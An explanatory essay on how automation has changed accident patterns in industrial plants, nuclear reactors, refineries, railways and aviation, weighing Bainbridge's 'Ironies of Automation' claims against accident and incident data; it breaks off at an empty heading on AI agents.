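At Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, a tank's level gauge stuck at about 3 am while a pipeline kept filling the tank. The ordinary high-level alarms used the same gauge, so they didn't sound. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold its lever in the working position. Nobody had fitted one, apparently because staff didn't understand what the padlock was for. Petrol spilled from the roof for over 20 minutes before the vapour exploded at 6:01 am, injuring 43 people.

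The gauge and its alarms shared a fault. The switch was separate from the gauge but was out of action at the same time. The gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months, and staff had never dealt with the cause. Adding another sensor would not have fixed this poor maintenance. Managers who tolerate one faulty safeguard are likely to tolerate others, so poor maintenance can cause safeguards that designers treated as independent to fail together.

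### Reactor shutdowns and digital failures

The clearest long-term improvement is in unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns, often called scrams. According to industry figures, the median US reactor had about seven scrams per 7,000 hours of operation (roughly a typical year's running time) in 1980 and about one in 1990.

A shutdown is usually a protective layer working as intended, so a lower rate means that fewer disturbances became serious enough to trigger one. Digital control can't explain much of the improvement in the 1980s, because US reactors still relied mostly on analogue equipment. Better maintenance, simulators and training after Three Mile Island are more likely causes. Owners also had reason to prevent shutdowns, because they lose a lot of money when a reactor stops.

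The shutdown rate is now low enough that further progress is harder to see. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* lists 779 shutdowns since 2011, including those that operators started by hand. The peak was 69 in 2013, or around 0.7 per reactor, since the United States had about 100 reactors that year. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) also found a significant fall from 2013 to 2022 in general disturbances that shut down pressurised-water reactors, the more common of the two US types.

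Serious close calls may not have become rarer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks "precursors", which are events or faults that make damage to a reactor core more likely. Their overall rate fell over a decade, but the more important ones, which carried at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, showed no clear trend. These are so rare that a moderate improvement could easily go undetected.

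Digital upgrades have brought their own failures. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) found 43 digital control failures in 1,580 mandatory reports that US reactor operators filed about significant events from 2016 to 2023. The failures were split almost evenly between hardware and software. Digital failures grew from 1.4% of reports to 5.6% and caused 19 unexpected shutdowns, about one in 18 of all such shutdowns.

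The fourfold rise in that share doesn't show that digital equipment became less reliable, because reactors were also installing more of it. Nobody has consistent data on how many devices were in use or for how long. In a broader industry database, the yearly number of digital failures has been fairly stable since the early 2000s. If the amount of digital equipment grew over that time, the average device may have become more reliable.

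Common-cause failures are a bigger worry. Liu and colleagues cite a Brookhaven National Laboratory review of 97 digital failures from 2005 to 2015, 18 of which were confirmed or potential common-cause failures.

### Refinery leaks and large losses

US refineries made most of their measured progress before 2016. The American Petroleum Institute collects reports of "Tier 1" events, the most serious class of leaks and other unplanned releases. The five-year average rate of these events fell by 33% between 2012 and 2025, but it has been roughly flat in recent years. The yearly rate was 0.055 in 2016 and 0.057 in 2025.

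Under API's reporting standard, these rates are per 200,000 hours worked, or about 100 full-time workers for a year. This complicates comparisons when automation reduces staffing. If a refinery automated some jobs, cut its workforce by a fifth and had as many leaks as before, its rate would rise by 25%. The number of events per reporting refinery avoids this problem and shows a similar trend, falling from 1.36 in 2012 to 0.88 in 2016 and 0.84 in 2025.

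Trade bodies sometimes describe the trend more favourably. *Health & Safety*, from the American refining and petrochemical association AFPM, reports that Tier 1 rates halved in a decade. API's five-year average fell by only 26% between 2015 and 2025, though AFPM's figure also includes petrochemical plants and may cover different years.

In oil and gas production, the fatal accident rate per hour worked has fallen by more than 90% since 1985, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Report Presents Complex Safety Picture as Fatalities Rise but Fatality Rate Dips*. Many of the deaths it counts were from falls, vehicle crashes and other accidents that have little to do with process control. Explosions, fires and burns accounted for 41% of the 32 deaths in 2024.

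The insurance broker Marsh ranks the hydrocarbon industry's most expensive accidents by property damage, adjusted for inflation. Marsh's *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974–2025* added only one accident, compared with 14 in the previous edition. However, some of those 14 had happened more than two years earlier. The list doesn't compare losses with the number of plants or the amount of oil they process, so it can't show whether the risk per plant changed. It also leaves out deaths and injuries.

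Marsh attributes many recent losses to failures of competence, checking and discipline, and few to new engineering problems. The one new entry, a California refinery fire in February 2025, began while workers were preparing for maintenance, so more advanced process control might not have prevented it.

### Did alarm standards help?

Alarm standards have probably made control rooms calmer in normal operation. At Toledo, operators received about five alarms an hour in January 2022, which is easily manageable. In an engineering dissertation, Snelgar studied a site that had never managed its alarms and projected that fixing the worst ones could cut the average alarm rate by 40%.

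The evidence is much weaker for upsets, when alarms matter most. No study seems to have compared accident rates at similar plants with and without these standards. The effect of the standards would be difficult to isolate, because a company that takes alarms seriously probably also takes maintenance seriously.

### How close is the match with aviation?

Accidents in automated plants resemble those in aviation, but there is much less evidence that the overall pattern is the same. Airbus can compare generations of jets over the same years, but nobody appears to have made a similar comparison of plants with different levels of automation. Industry bodies don't count how many accidents involve alarm floods or confusion about automatic controls, so it is unclear whether these accidents became more common or only better known.

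Plant operators, like pilots, can lose practice when automation handles routine work, and Bainbridge drew on process control for her 1983 paper. But plant operators can often stop the process, while the crew of Air France 447 had to keep flying. The operators at Milford Haven and Toledo had hours to shut down but continued operating.

They had reasons to keep running besides the cost of lost production. Shutting down and restarting a plant is risky, as Texas City showed, and Toledo's worst month for alarm floods before the fire was July 2022, when it was starting up after an outage. A nuclear reactor also keeps producing heat after it shuts down and still needs cooling, so the core at Three Mile Island could melt even though the automatic shutdown had worked.

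The case for more automation in some plants is therefore stronger than the accident stories suggest. A simple, independent device that stops the flow when a vessel is too full would probably have prevented the disasters at Texas City, Buncefield and Toledo. Such a device has one narrow task and its action is fairly safe, so a false activation usually causes financial loss rather than deaths. MCAS also had a narrow task, but a false activation pushed an aircraft towards the ground.

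## How did accidents change on automated railways?

Fatal train accidents became much rarer as railways automated. Unlike an autopilot, most railway automation can respond to a failure by stopping the train. In the accidents that automation caused, the signalling system had usually lost information about a train's location or a speed limit.

### From train protection to trains without staff

The simplest form of automatic train protection, used on some underground railways since the early 1900s, is a metal arm beside the track. It rises when the signal is red and trips a brake valve on any train that passes.

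Modern systems act before the train reaches the danger. An onboard computer tracks the distance to the next stopping point or lower speed limit and calculates how fast the train can go and still brake in time. At speed v and a steady braking rate a, the stopping distance is v²/2a. A train that slows by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 1.4 km to stop from 160 km/h and about 350 metres from 80 km/h.

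The American version is positive train control (PTC). According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), PTC also takes into account the train's weight and the slope of the track. It first warns the driver, then applies the ordinary brakes, and uses the emergency brakes if necessary. The driver can't override it and can release the brakes only after the train has stopped.

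Train protection is the lowest of four standard grades of automation:

| Grade | Who drives between stations | Who works the doors | Who deals with problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver, with train protection | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Computer | Usually the driver | Driver |
| 3 | Computer | Attendant or computer | Attendant on board |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Control room or roving staff |

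### Why stopping is usually safe

Rails hold a train up and keep it on course, and the signalling should keep other trains away, so a stopped train needs nothing more from its driver or computers for the moment. Railway engineers can therefore design equipment to stop the train if a wire breaks or a signal is lost, which they call fail-safe design. An airliner can't stop in flight, because it needs forward speed to stay in the air.

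But stopping isn't always safe. In 2003 an arsonist set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea. A second train stopped beside it and couldn't leave after the power went off. The fire killed 192 people, most of them on the second train. Trains also need grip to stop. In October 2024 a train on the Cambrian line in Wales slid past its stopping place with its emergency brakes on and hit another train, killing a passenger.

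Unnecessary stops also cost money and delay trains. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) reports that PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains in 2023 because of faults outside the train. The rules generally barred such trains from leaving, which could strand passengers, so the agency proposed letting these trains run at reduced speed during widespread outages.

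### Fatal accidents in Europe

Most railway deaths do not happen in train accidents. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) reports that 750 people died in significant railway accidents in the EU in 2024. About 66% were on the tracks without permission and 26% died at level crossings. *Rail Safety* (Evans, 2022) attributes about 3% of railway deaths, excluding suicides, to train accidents. Total deaths are therefore a poor measure of what train protection achieves.

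Fatal collisions and derailments are a better measure. Andrew Evans, a statistician at Imperial College London, has tracked them for decades. He found that their rate in Europe fell by 78% between 1990 and 2019, to 0.85 per billion train-kilometres, according to a summary by PACTS, a British transport safety council.

Train protection explains part of this. ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) reports that the share of accidents in which a train passed a red signal fell from 40% in the 1990s to 21% in the 2010s, which Evans attributes to the spread of train protection. But his earlier working paper concluded that the broad mix of causes hadn't changed over the long term, so the fall may depend on how he grouped the accidents.

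The overall accident rate fell by about 5.6% a year, which would make it 68% lower in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Given red-signal accidents' share of the total in each decade, that means they fell by about 83% and all others by about 58%. If red-signal accidents had also fallen by only 58%, the total decline would have been about 15% smaller, which is a rough estimate of train protection's contribution. Train protection may have contributed more, because it also prevents speeding accidents, which are in the other group. But better driver training could explain some of the extra fall in red-signal accidents.

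The decline may have stalled since. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Report on Railway Safety and Interoperability in the EU* (2024) counts 18 fatal collisions and derailments from 2020 to 2022. At Evans' 2019 rate, the expected number would be about 12, and the chance of 18 or more would be about one in 20. In January 2026, a high-speed derailment in southern Spain killed at least 39 people, according to Associated Press' *A look at some of Europe's deadliest train accidents in recent years* (2026). Even so, from 2012 to 2021, train passengers in the EU had about the same low risk of death per kilometre as airline passengers.

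### Britain before and after train protection

Britain's record separates the accidents that train protection could have prevented from the others. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, classified 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns this way. His counts give these rates per billion train-kilometres:

| Period | Preventable by train protection | Not preventable by it |
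|---|---|---|
| 1967–1981 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1982–2001 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 2002–2019 | 0 | 0.2 |

Britain installed a simplified form of train protection at its most important signals, mostly between 2000 and 2003. Preventable accidents then disappeared, but their rate had already fallen by about 60% between the first two periods. Other accidents fell by about 90% after 2001. If preventable accidents had fallen by the same percentage, we would expect about one in the last 18 years, with around a 30% chance of none. So we can't conclude from the fatal accidents alone that the new equipment worked.

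Near misses are more common than accidents and provide better evidence. The Office of Rail and Road's *Signals passed at danger* says that serious incidents of trains passing red signals, and the risk from them, have fallen greatly since Britain introduced the equipment.

### Positive train control in the United States

American safety investigators first recommended positive train control (PTC) after a head-on collision in 1969, according to Trains Magazine (2021). Congress required it on many lines in 2008, after a commuter train driver who had been texting passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California. His train hit a freight train, and 25 people died. Railways finished installing the system in December 2020.

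It is still unclear how many accidents PTC has prevented. *Enhancing Canadian Railway Safety* (Rad, Soltaninejad and colleagues, 2024) covers 10,598 US accidents and incidents from 2018 to 2022. PTC was in effect in only 232 of them, and in those, human error made up a smaller share of the causes, and mechanical and electrical failures a larger one. We would expect this if PTC prevents human errors, but it doesn't show that mechanical failures became more common. The study lacked figures for how far trains ran with and without PTC, so it couldn't compare accident rates.

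GoRail's *FRA data shows major rail safety gains in 2025* reports that accidents related to human factors have fallen 41% since 2005, while accidents caused by the track have fallen 53%. Positive train control (PTC) can't repair track, so much of the improvement must have other causes. The Transportation Research Board's *Quick-Response Research on Long-Term Strategic Issues* (2025) lists a study of PTC's impact that began in December 2025.

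Positive train control (PTC) also doesn't prevent every collision. Associated Press (2024) reported that three Norfolk Southern trains collided in Pennsylvania in March 2024 in circumstances that would not have triggered it. The NTSB wants railways to use new technology to locate the rear of the train ahead, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB urges rail industry to take positive train control to the next*.

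### Are driverless metros safer?

Driverless metros have a good safety record, but there doesn't appear to be a reliable comparison of their accident rates with those of staffed metros. No passenger seems to have died in a collision or derailment on a driverless metro, though such accidents have injured people. In Osaka in 1993, a train on an automated line failed to stop at a terminus, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a driverless train left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring at least 14. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors.

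The lack of deaths is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The International Association of Public Transport counted about 1,000 km of fully automated metro lines in 2018. If a train ran every four minutes in each direction for 18 hours a day, trains on those lines would have covered about 200 million kilometres a year. At the 2019 accident rate for Europe's main lines, there would be about one fatal collision or derailment every six years. The network was much smaller in earlier decades, so it could have avoided a fatal accident by luck even if it were no safer than a main line.

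Driverless metros also tend to be new and closed off from other traffic, and many have platform doors that stop people from falling onto the track. Staffed metros can have these features too, so not having a driver may make little difference by itself. A fair comparison would match lines of similar age and design.

### Fort Totten, 2009

Washington's Metro normally ran its trains automatically, with an operator in the cab. It detected trains by sending an electrical signal through each section of track. A train's wheels diverted this signal away from the receiver, so the system treated a section as occupied when no signal arrived. A broken wire would also keep the signal from arriving, making trains stop unnecessarily.

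The designers had not allowed for a false signal that looked like the real one. On June 17, 2009, after replacing a part near Fort Totten station, technicians turned up the transmitter's power. Unwanted oscillations in the electronics then reached the receiver through the equipment rack, so the track section appeared empty even with a train on it. Almost every train that crossed it over the next five days went undetected, according to NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

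A train with enough speed could roll through the faulty section to the next one, where the system would detect it again. But on June 22 a train entered the faulty section slowly because of congestion. The system sent speed commands only to trains it could detect, so this train received none, defaulted to a speed limit of zero, and stopped there.

The train behind had also stopped. The track ahead now appeared empty to the control system, so it commanded the train to accelerate to 55 mph. The operator applied the emergency brake, but a curve had hidden the stopped train until it was too late to avoid a collision. She and eight passengers died.

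Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure, a fault that leaves the railway in an unsafe condition. The automatic stop made it worse by leaving the train in the path of another that had no indication it was there, although stopping is a sensible response to missing data when a train is considered on its own.

The control room's computers detected signs of trouble, but they produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, and the alarms cleared themselves. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

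In 2005, the same kind of fault had caused two near-collisions close to Rosslyn station. Metro then developed a better test for track circuits, which would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about it.

### The Cambrian line and Joo Koon, 2017

On the Cambrian line, the signalling system sends speed limits to a screen in the driver's cab. On the evening of October 19, 2017, a signalling computer restarted automatically and failed to reload the temporary speed restrictions. The signallers' display still showed them as loaded. The next day, a train approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where a temporary limit of 30 km/h was supposed to give people time to get out of the way.

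Nobody was hurt. Staff discovered the problem because a driver reported a fault with the information on his screen. The onboard equipment could enforce only the limits it received, so it did not brake the train. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the signallers' display was misleading because it showed the intended state of the system instead of its actual state.

At Singapore's Joo Koon station on November 15, 2017, one train hit another that had stopped at the platform, injuring 38 people. The line was changing to a new signalling system. When the first train passed over a faulty trackside circuit, the system mistakenly removed a software protection from it. The signalling then treated the six-car train as if it had only three cars. The train behind stopped about 11 metres away, then moved forward again and hit it at about 16 km/h.

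Both failures happened while the system was changing state, during a restart on the Cambrian line and during a transition between old and new equipment in Singapore. Testing the automation only in normal operation could easily have missed them.

### Santiago de Compostela, 2013

More automation would probably have prevented one of Europe's worst recent train accidents. On July 24, 2013, a train derailed on a curve near Santiago de Compostela in Spain. Channels TV's *The most deadly train disasters in Europe since 2000* (2026) reports that 80 people died and that the train was going twice the speed limit. The driver had just ended a phone call with the conductor. In 2024 a court sentenced the driver and a safety director to two and a half years each in prison.

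Most of the new high-speed line had a European system that could continuously enforce speed limits, but it ended a few kilometres before the curve. The operator had also switched off the equipment on this type of train because of technical problems. An older system was still in use, but it didn't enforce the drop to 80 km/h at the curve.

A train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared takes almost two kilometres to slow from 200 to 80 km/h. A driver who loses track of his position for less than a minute can therefore miss the point where he has to brake. After the accident, the railway installed beacons to enforce a gradual reduction in speed.

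The European Union Agency for Railways says uneven protection of tracks and level crossings seems to be one of the main reasons rail safety differs so much between European countries. In 2023, two trains collided head-on at Tempi, Greece, on a line without working automatic protection, killing 57 people.

### Which of aviation's problems appear on railways?

Railways have had accidents in which automation acted on false data, as it did on the 737 MAX. Fort Totten is the clearest example, and Joo Koon is similar. The Cambrian incident involved missing data, but the system also failed to detect that it was wrong.

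Failed takeovers are much rarer on railways because a train can stop before a person resumes control. They can still happen when staff restart a stopped train. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a driver was manually operating an empty train on a driverless line after a fault. It hit a passenger train head-on, injuring more than 200 people.

Confusion about modes also seems less common on railways than in aviation, although no one appears to have measured it consistently. A train driver mainly controls speed along a fixed track, while a pilot has to manage speed, height and direction together, and changing one can affect the others. Train drivers therefore have fewer ways to misunderstand the automation, and stopping the train resolves many of the misunderstandings that do occur.

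Losing hand-driving skill should also matter less on railways, since drivers rarely have to recover from anything as difficult as an aircraft stall. But relying too much on automation can still be dangerous. The Fort Totten operator had good reason to expect the system to stop her train, as it had probably done many times in heavy traffic. Even an operator who distrusted it might not have prevented the collision, because a fast train often needs more distance to stop than the driver can see.

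## Does automation leave people with the hardest tasks?

Automation often leaves people with hard tasks, but it has also left them with easy ones and taken over some of the hardest. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation doesn't necessarily remove the difficulties of a job, and that it can make the difficult parts harder by taking away the easy ones. She didn't predict that automation would cause more accidents.

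### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and want to replace them. They automate what they can and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Those tasks usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An operator who once controlled the process well may now overcorrect and make it swing back and forth. Taking over also requires knowing how the process behaves, which people mostly learn by controlling it. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that operators were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills.

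An operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator taking over from automation may have only seconds. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarms fail. If designers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge those decisions.

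She allowed for exceptions. If a process can stop simply and cheaply, it should shut down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, automation has to respond, because no operator can react in time. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

Her argument includes at least five claims that evidence could contradict:

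| Claim | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|
| Leftover tasks: people keep what designers couldn't automate, so their remaining work is harder | People keep easy tasks while automation takes over hard ones |
| Skill loss: operators lose skills and knowledge they don't use | Operators without practice do as well as those with it |
| Monitoring: people are bad at watching automation that rarely fails | Operators catch rare failures as reliably as common ones |
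| Takeovers: people must step in when control is hardest and they are least prepared | Crews handle rare takeovers as well as routine flying |
| Growing dependence: the more advanced the system, the more crucial the operator | Systems stay safe as the operator's role shrinks |

Much of the published support for Bainbridge's claims comes from selected accidents. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* (2018), which borrows her title, matches the claims to accidents involving aircraft, a cruise ship, a pipeline and a train. Strauch worked for the NTSB and helped investigate several of them. Such cases show that the problems Bainbridge described occur, but not how often. A case chosen because it fits a claim also can't contradict it.

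### Are the leftover tasks the hardest?

The 737 MAX fits the claim about leftover tasks well. Boeing automated a small correction to the aircraft's handling and left pilots to deal with its failure. They had to diagnose software they had never heard of while several false warnings went off.

Pilots' ordinary work also seems to have become more demanding in some ways. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group concluded that pilots now need to manage complex systems while keeping the older flying skills. Only about one flight in ten follows the plan the crew first entered into the flight management system, so pilots often have to adapt. People the group interviewed also worried that failures without a checklist might be becoming more common as cockpit systems become more interconnected, although this was an impression rather than a count.

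The claim that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks fits accidents in plants and on railways less well. At Texas City, Buncefield, Toledo and Santiago de Compostela, people were left with tasks that engineers already knew how to automate, such as stopping the flow into a full vessel or braking for a curve. People still had these tasks because the automation was missing, broken or switched off.

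Automation has also taken over tasks that people find very difficult. Envelope protection keeps an aircraft just short of a stall while the pilot pulls back as hard as possible, and collision avoidance systems calculate within seconds which aircraft should climb. Automation therefore leaves people with the hardest tasks only in some designs. Which tasks are left to people depends on cost and maintenance as well as difficulty, and the tasks that designers can't automate keep changing.

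### Skill and monitoring

The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim about skill loss. In simulators, airline pilots still flew fairly well by hand but were worse at keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faulty instruments. Poor performance doesn't always mean that automation eroded a skill, though. Strauch describes a captain who had failed two flight examinations, both at least partly because of poor instrument approaches, and passed each on his second attempt. He then usually let the autopilot fly such approaches. In 1994, in cloud and light snow near Columbus, Ohio, the autopilot followed the approach path accurately, but the aircraft had no automatic speed control, and the captain let it slow until it stalled and crashed. Automation had probably hidden an existing weakness.

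The monitoring claim has stronger support, mostly from laboratory experiments in which busy people missed failures of reliable automation. Strauch adds three airline accidents in which crews relied on an autothrottle and didn't notice that the speed was wrong. A DC-10 landed too fast in New York in 1984, and two other aircraft got too slow at Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013. He finds it striking that the same error recurred even though the accident reports were widely read. But three accidents in almost 30 years of worldwide flying suggest that crews usually notice in time, so Bainbridge's statement that such monitoring is "humanly impossible" is too strong if taken literally.

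She was right that automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. In 1985 a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. Once the autopilot was no longer in control, the aircraft fell into a spiral dive. The crew recovered and landed, but the NTSB faulted the captain for not monitoring his instruments properly. He would have had more warning if the autopilot had made it obvious that its corrections were increasing.

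### Are takeovers harder than ordinary control?

A 2006 accident on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* closely resembled Bainbridge's description of a takeover. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic steering system, and the ship's heading began to wander. They raised the limit on how sharply the ship could turn, which made the problem worse, then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. As the turns grew, he switched to manual steering, but his corrections made the ship swing further each time. It leaned 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

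The second mate did what operators are normally told to do when automation behaves strangely. But he didn't know the settings, so he had to find the cause and steer the ship at the same time.

Ordinary flights provide some evidence that doesn't depend on which accidents are studied. When an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast, the crew should usually abandon the landing. In the working group's observations, crews did this on only 3% of unstable approaches, and in 98% of those abandoned landings the aircraft exceeded a limit, such as the maximum speed for its flaps. Pilots train to abandon landings but seldom have to do it. The finding supports the idea that people do rare tasks poorly under pressure, though it doesn't show that automation made them worse.

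Taking over from automation is less dangerous when the operator can stop the process, which the crew of Air France 447 could not do in flight. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and for more than 17 hours its controllers mistook the alarms for signs of a gap in the flow of oil. Their supervisors agreed with them, as Bainbridge might have expected, since supervisors get little practice either. The controllers restarted the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, which forced more oil out of the break, and the leak eventually released over 800,000 gallons. If they had kept the pumps off until someone had checked the line, they would have greatly reduced the damage, even with the wrong diagnosis.

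### Why takeovers can get worse while flying gets safer

Strauch accepts that serious accidents have become rarer in aviation, refining and nuclear power, and credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument. The rate of accidents from failed takeovers is the number of takeovers per flight multiplied by the chance that each one fails. In this invented example, automation makes takeovers 100 times rarer but 20 times as likely to fail:

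| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per takeover | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Takeovers per million flights | 1,000 | 10 |
| Takeovers that fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Accidents per million flights | 1 | 0.2 |

Accidents fall by 80%, even though pilots who have to take over are much more likely to crash. The risk to passengers would return to its old level only if one in ten takeovers ended in a crash.

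In this example, pilots also lose practice at taking over. A pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career would have about 15 takeovers before automation and an average of 0.15 after it, so about six in seven pilots would never have one.

But the failure rate could have risen without pilots getting worse. Suppose ten of the original 1,000 takeovers were always difficult and failed one time in 50, causing 0.2 accidents per million flights. The other 990 were easier and caused the remaining 0.8. If automation eliminates the easier ones, the average failure rate rises twentyfold. Bainbridge described both this effect and the loss of skill, but accident records can't separate them because nobody consistently counts successful takeovers. More practice would help with lost skill but might do less for situations that were always difficult.

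The same numbers cast doubt on the claim that operators become more crucial. If every takeover would end in a crash without a pilot, pilots prevent 999 accidents per million flights before automation and 9.8 after it. Removing them from the automated aircraft would still make accidents 50 times as common. No airline flies passengers in the same aircraft without pilots, so we don't know whether real airliners work like this.

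### The accidents that people prevent

Accident records include failed takeovers but mostly leave out successful ones. Trained observers saw malfunctions on 20% of the flights they watched. If that rate holds worldwide, crews deal with malfunctions on nearly eight million flights a year. Malfunctions contributed to over half of the major incidents the working group reviewed, but to only 15% of the accidents. The group regarded those incidents as cases in which pilots had dealt with the malfunction successfully.

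NASA researchers Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that this gap distorts decisions about automation. They note that people often justify reducing the role of pilots by citing human error as a factor in up to 80% of accidents, a figure that doesn't count the accidents pilots prevented. If a pilot makes one fatal mistake but prevents 20 crashes, an automated replacement that makes no mistakes but prevents only ten of those crashes would be worse.

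A later NASA estimate, reported in *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (Holbrook, 2024), is that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each time their error contributes to an accident. An intervention does not prove that the flight would otherwise have crashed. Dividing one malfunction in every five flights by IATA's 1.32 accidents per million flights gives a similar ratio, about 150,000 malfunctions per accident. Many of those malfunctions were probably minor, and automation or another safeguard might have handled some of the rest.

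Useful adjustments are also hard to tell from harmless or careless ones. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than ten million flights into 32 US airports, which found that only 12.4% of the flights fully followed the published arrival route and altitudes. Some of the other crews were avoiding storms or following a controller's instructions, but the flight data don't include the reasons. Pilots could explain them, but those NASA interviewed saw adapting to routine problems as part of the job and not worth reporting.

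*The ironies of 'human factors'*, a 2024 paper by Hollnagel and Dekker, goes further and argues that people's variability is indispensable because designers never fully anticipate real working conditions. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often variability helps and how often it hurts. The Toledo operators were also adapting when they hid two alarms on an overflowing tower.

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study sponsored by the FAA, examined 14 accidents that could have been worse. In 1989 an engine failure on United Airlines Flight 232 disabled all three hydraulic systems, and with them the normal flight controls. Engineers had considered this so unlikely that there was no checklist for it. The crew worked out how to steer by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 185 of the 296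 people on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

More often, the crews modified a procedure that almost fitted. In 2018, after an engine on Southwest Flight 1380 broke apart and damaged the aircraft, the captain descended more slowly than the checklist's standard speed and landed with less flap than the one-engine procedure specified, because she was worried about controlling the plane.

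These cases are as selective as Strauch's, but in the opposite direction. In half of them, extra pilots who happened to be on board helped the crew, and the captain of Flight 232 ranked luck first among the reasons anyone survived. NASA's *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II* suggests that "heroic saves" are the exception, and that pilots more often contribute to safety through everyday actions such as planning ahead.

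To count successes properly, observers would have to define an intervention in advance and then estimate what would have happened without it. Simulators could help by running the same failures with and without a pilot's response. Accident rates are a poor substitute because fatal accidents are so rare. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, with one fatal accident per ten million flights, the effect of a safety measure could take up to six years to show in the statistics.

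### When automation is the backup

Bainbridge mostly discussed people who back up a machine, but a machine can also back up a person. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after takeoff from New York. The captain decided to land on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. The A320's envelope protection helped by limiting how far he could raise the nose as he slowed the aircraft for the landing. Without that protection, he could easily have raised it too far while dealing with an unusual emergency.

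Emergency landing systems take full control of the aircraft. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved for a light aircraft in 2020, can start when a passenger presses a button or when the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, tells air traffic control, lands and stops the aircraft. In December 2025 it landed a twin-engine King Air in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure. The aircraft's operator said the two pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system in control.

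A computer that waits years for an emergency doesn't get bored or forget how to land, so it avoids two of the main problems Bainbridge described. It can still have a fault that nobody notices until the emergency, as the safety switch at Buncefield did. It also has to detect when to act. MCAS was meant to step in only in unusual conditions, but it activated during normal flight. Deciding when to take over from an unconscious pilot is easier than deciding when to override one who is awake and disagrees.

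### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers and regulators have considered relying on such backups to reduce the number of pilots in the cockpit. EASA studied having one pilot fly during cruise while the other rests, and having a single pilot for the whole flight. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers both.

EASA's study of single-pilot flying concluded that a level of safety equivalent to having two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, even if one pilot flies alone only during cruise, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that current technology couldn't adequately reduce the risks from incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking. Pilots'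 unions, which have an interest in keeping two pilots, welcomed the result. But EASA had been exploring how to permit these operations, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the risks.

The finding leaves open whether a single pilot could fly safely with better equipment. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide automatic safety backups before it reconsiders single-pilot flying.

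Simulator experiments reviewed by Sarter and colleagues suggest that a second pilot helps catch early warnings. When the airspeed readings disagreed, a warning light came on before more obvious alerts. Only 33% of single pilots noticed the light in time, compared with 56% of crews whose other pilot had been resting and 67% of normal crews. A pilot returning from rest also had the problem Bainbridge described in control rooms. In one case, the pilot who had been flying didn't say which checklist items were done, and the returning pilot wrongly assumed that the remaining items were complete.

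If an airliner's only pilot became incapacitated, the automation might have to land the plane. Sarter and colleagues cite an Australian estimate of one case of pilot incapacitation in every 34,000 flights. At that rate, the world's 38.7 million airline flights in 2025 would have had about 1,100 cases. If every flight had only one pilot, and the automation failed to land safely in one of every 1,000 cases, about one airliner a year would crash for this reason. The number might be lower because some incapacitated pilots could recover or still help. Even so, airlines had only eight fatal accidents from all causes in 2025, so a system that works 99.9% of the time might not be good enough.

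## Do AI agents show the same patterns so far?

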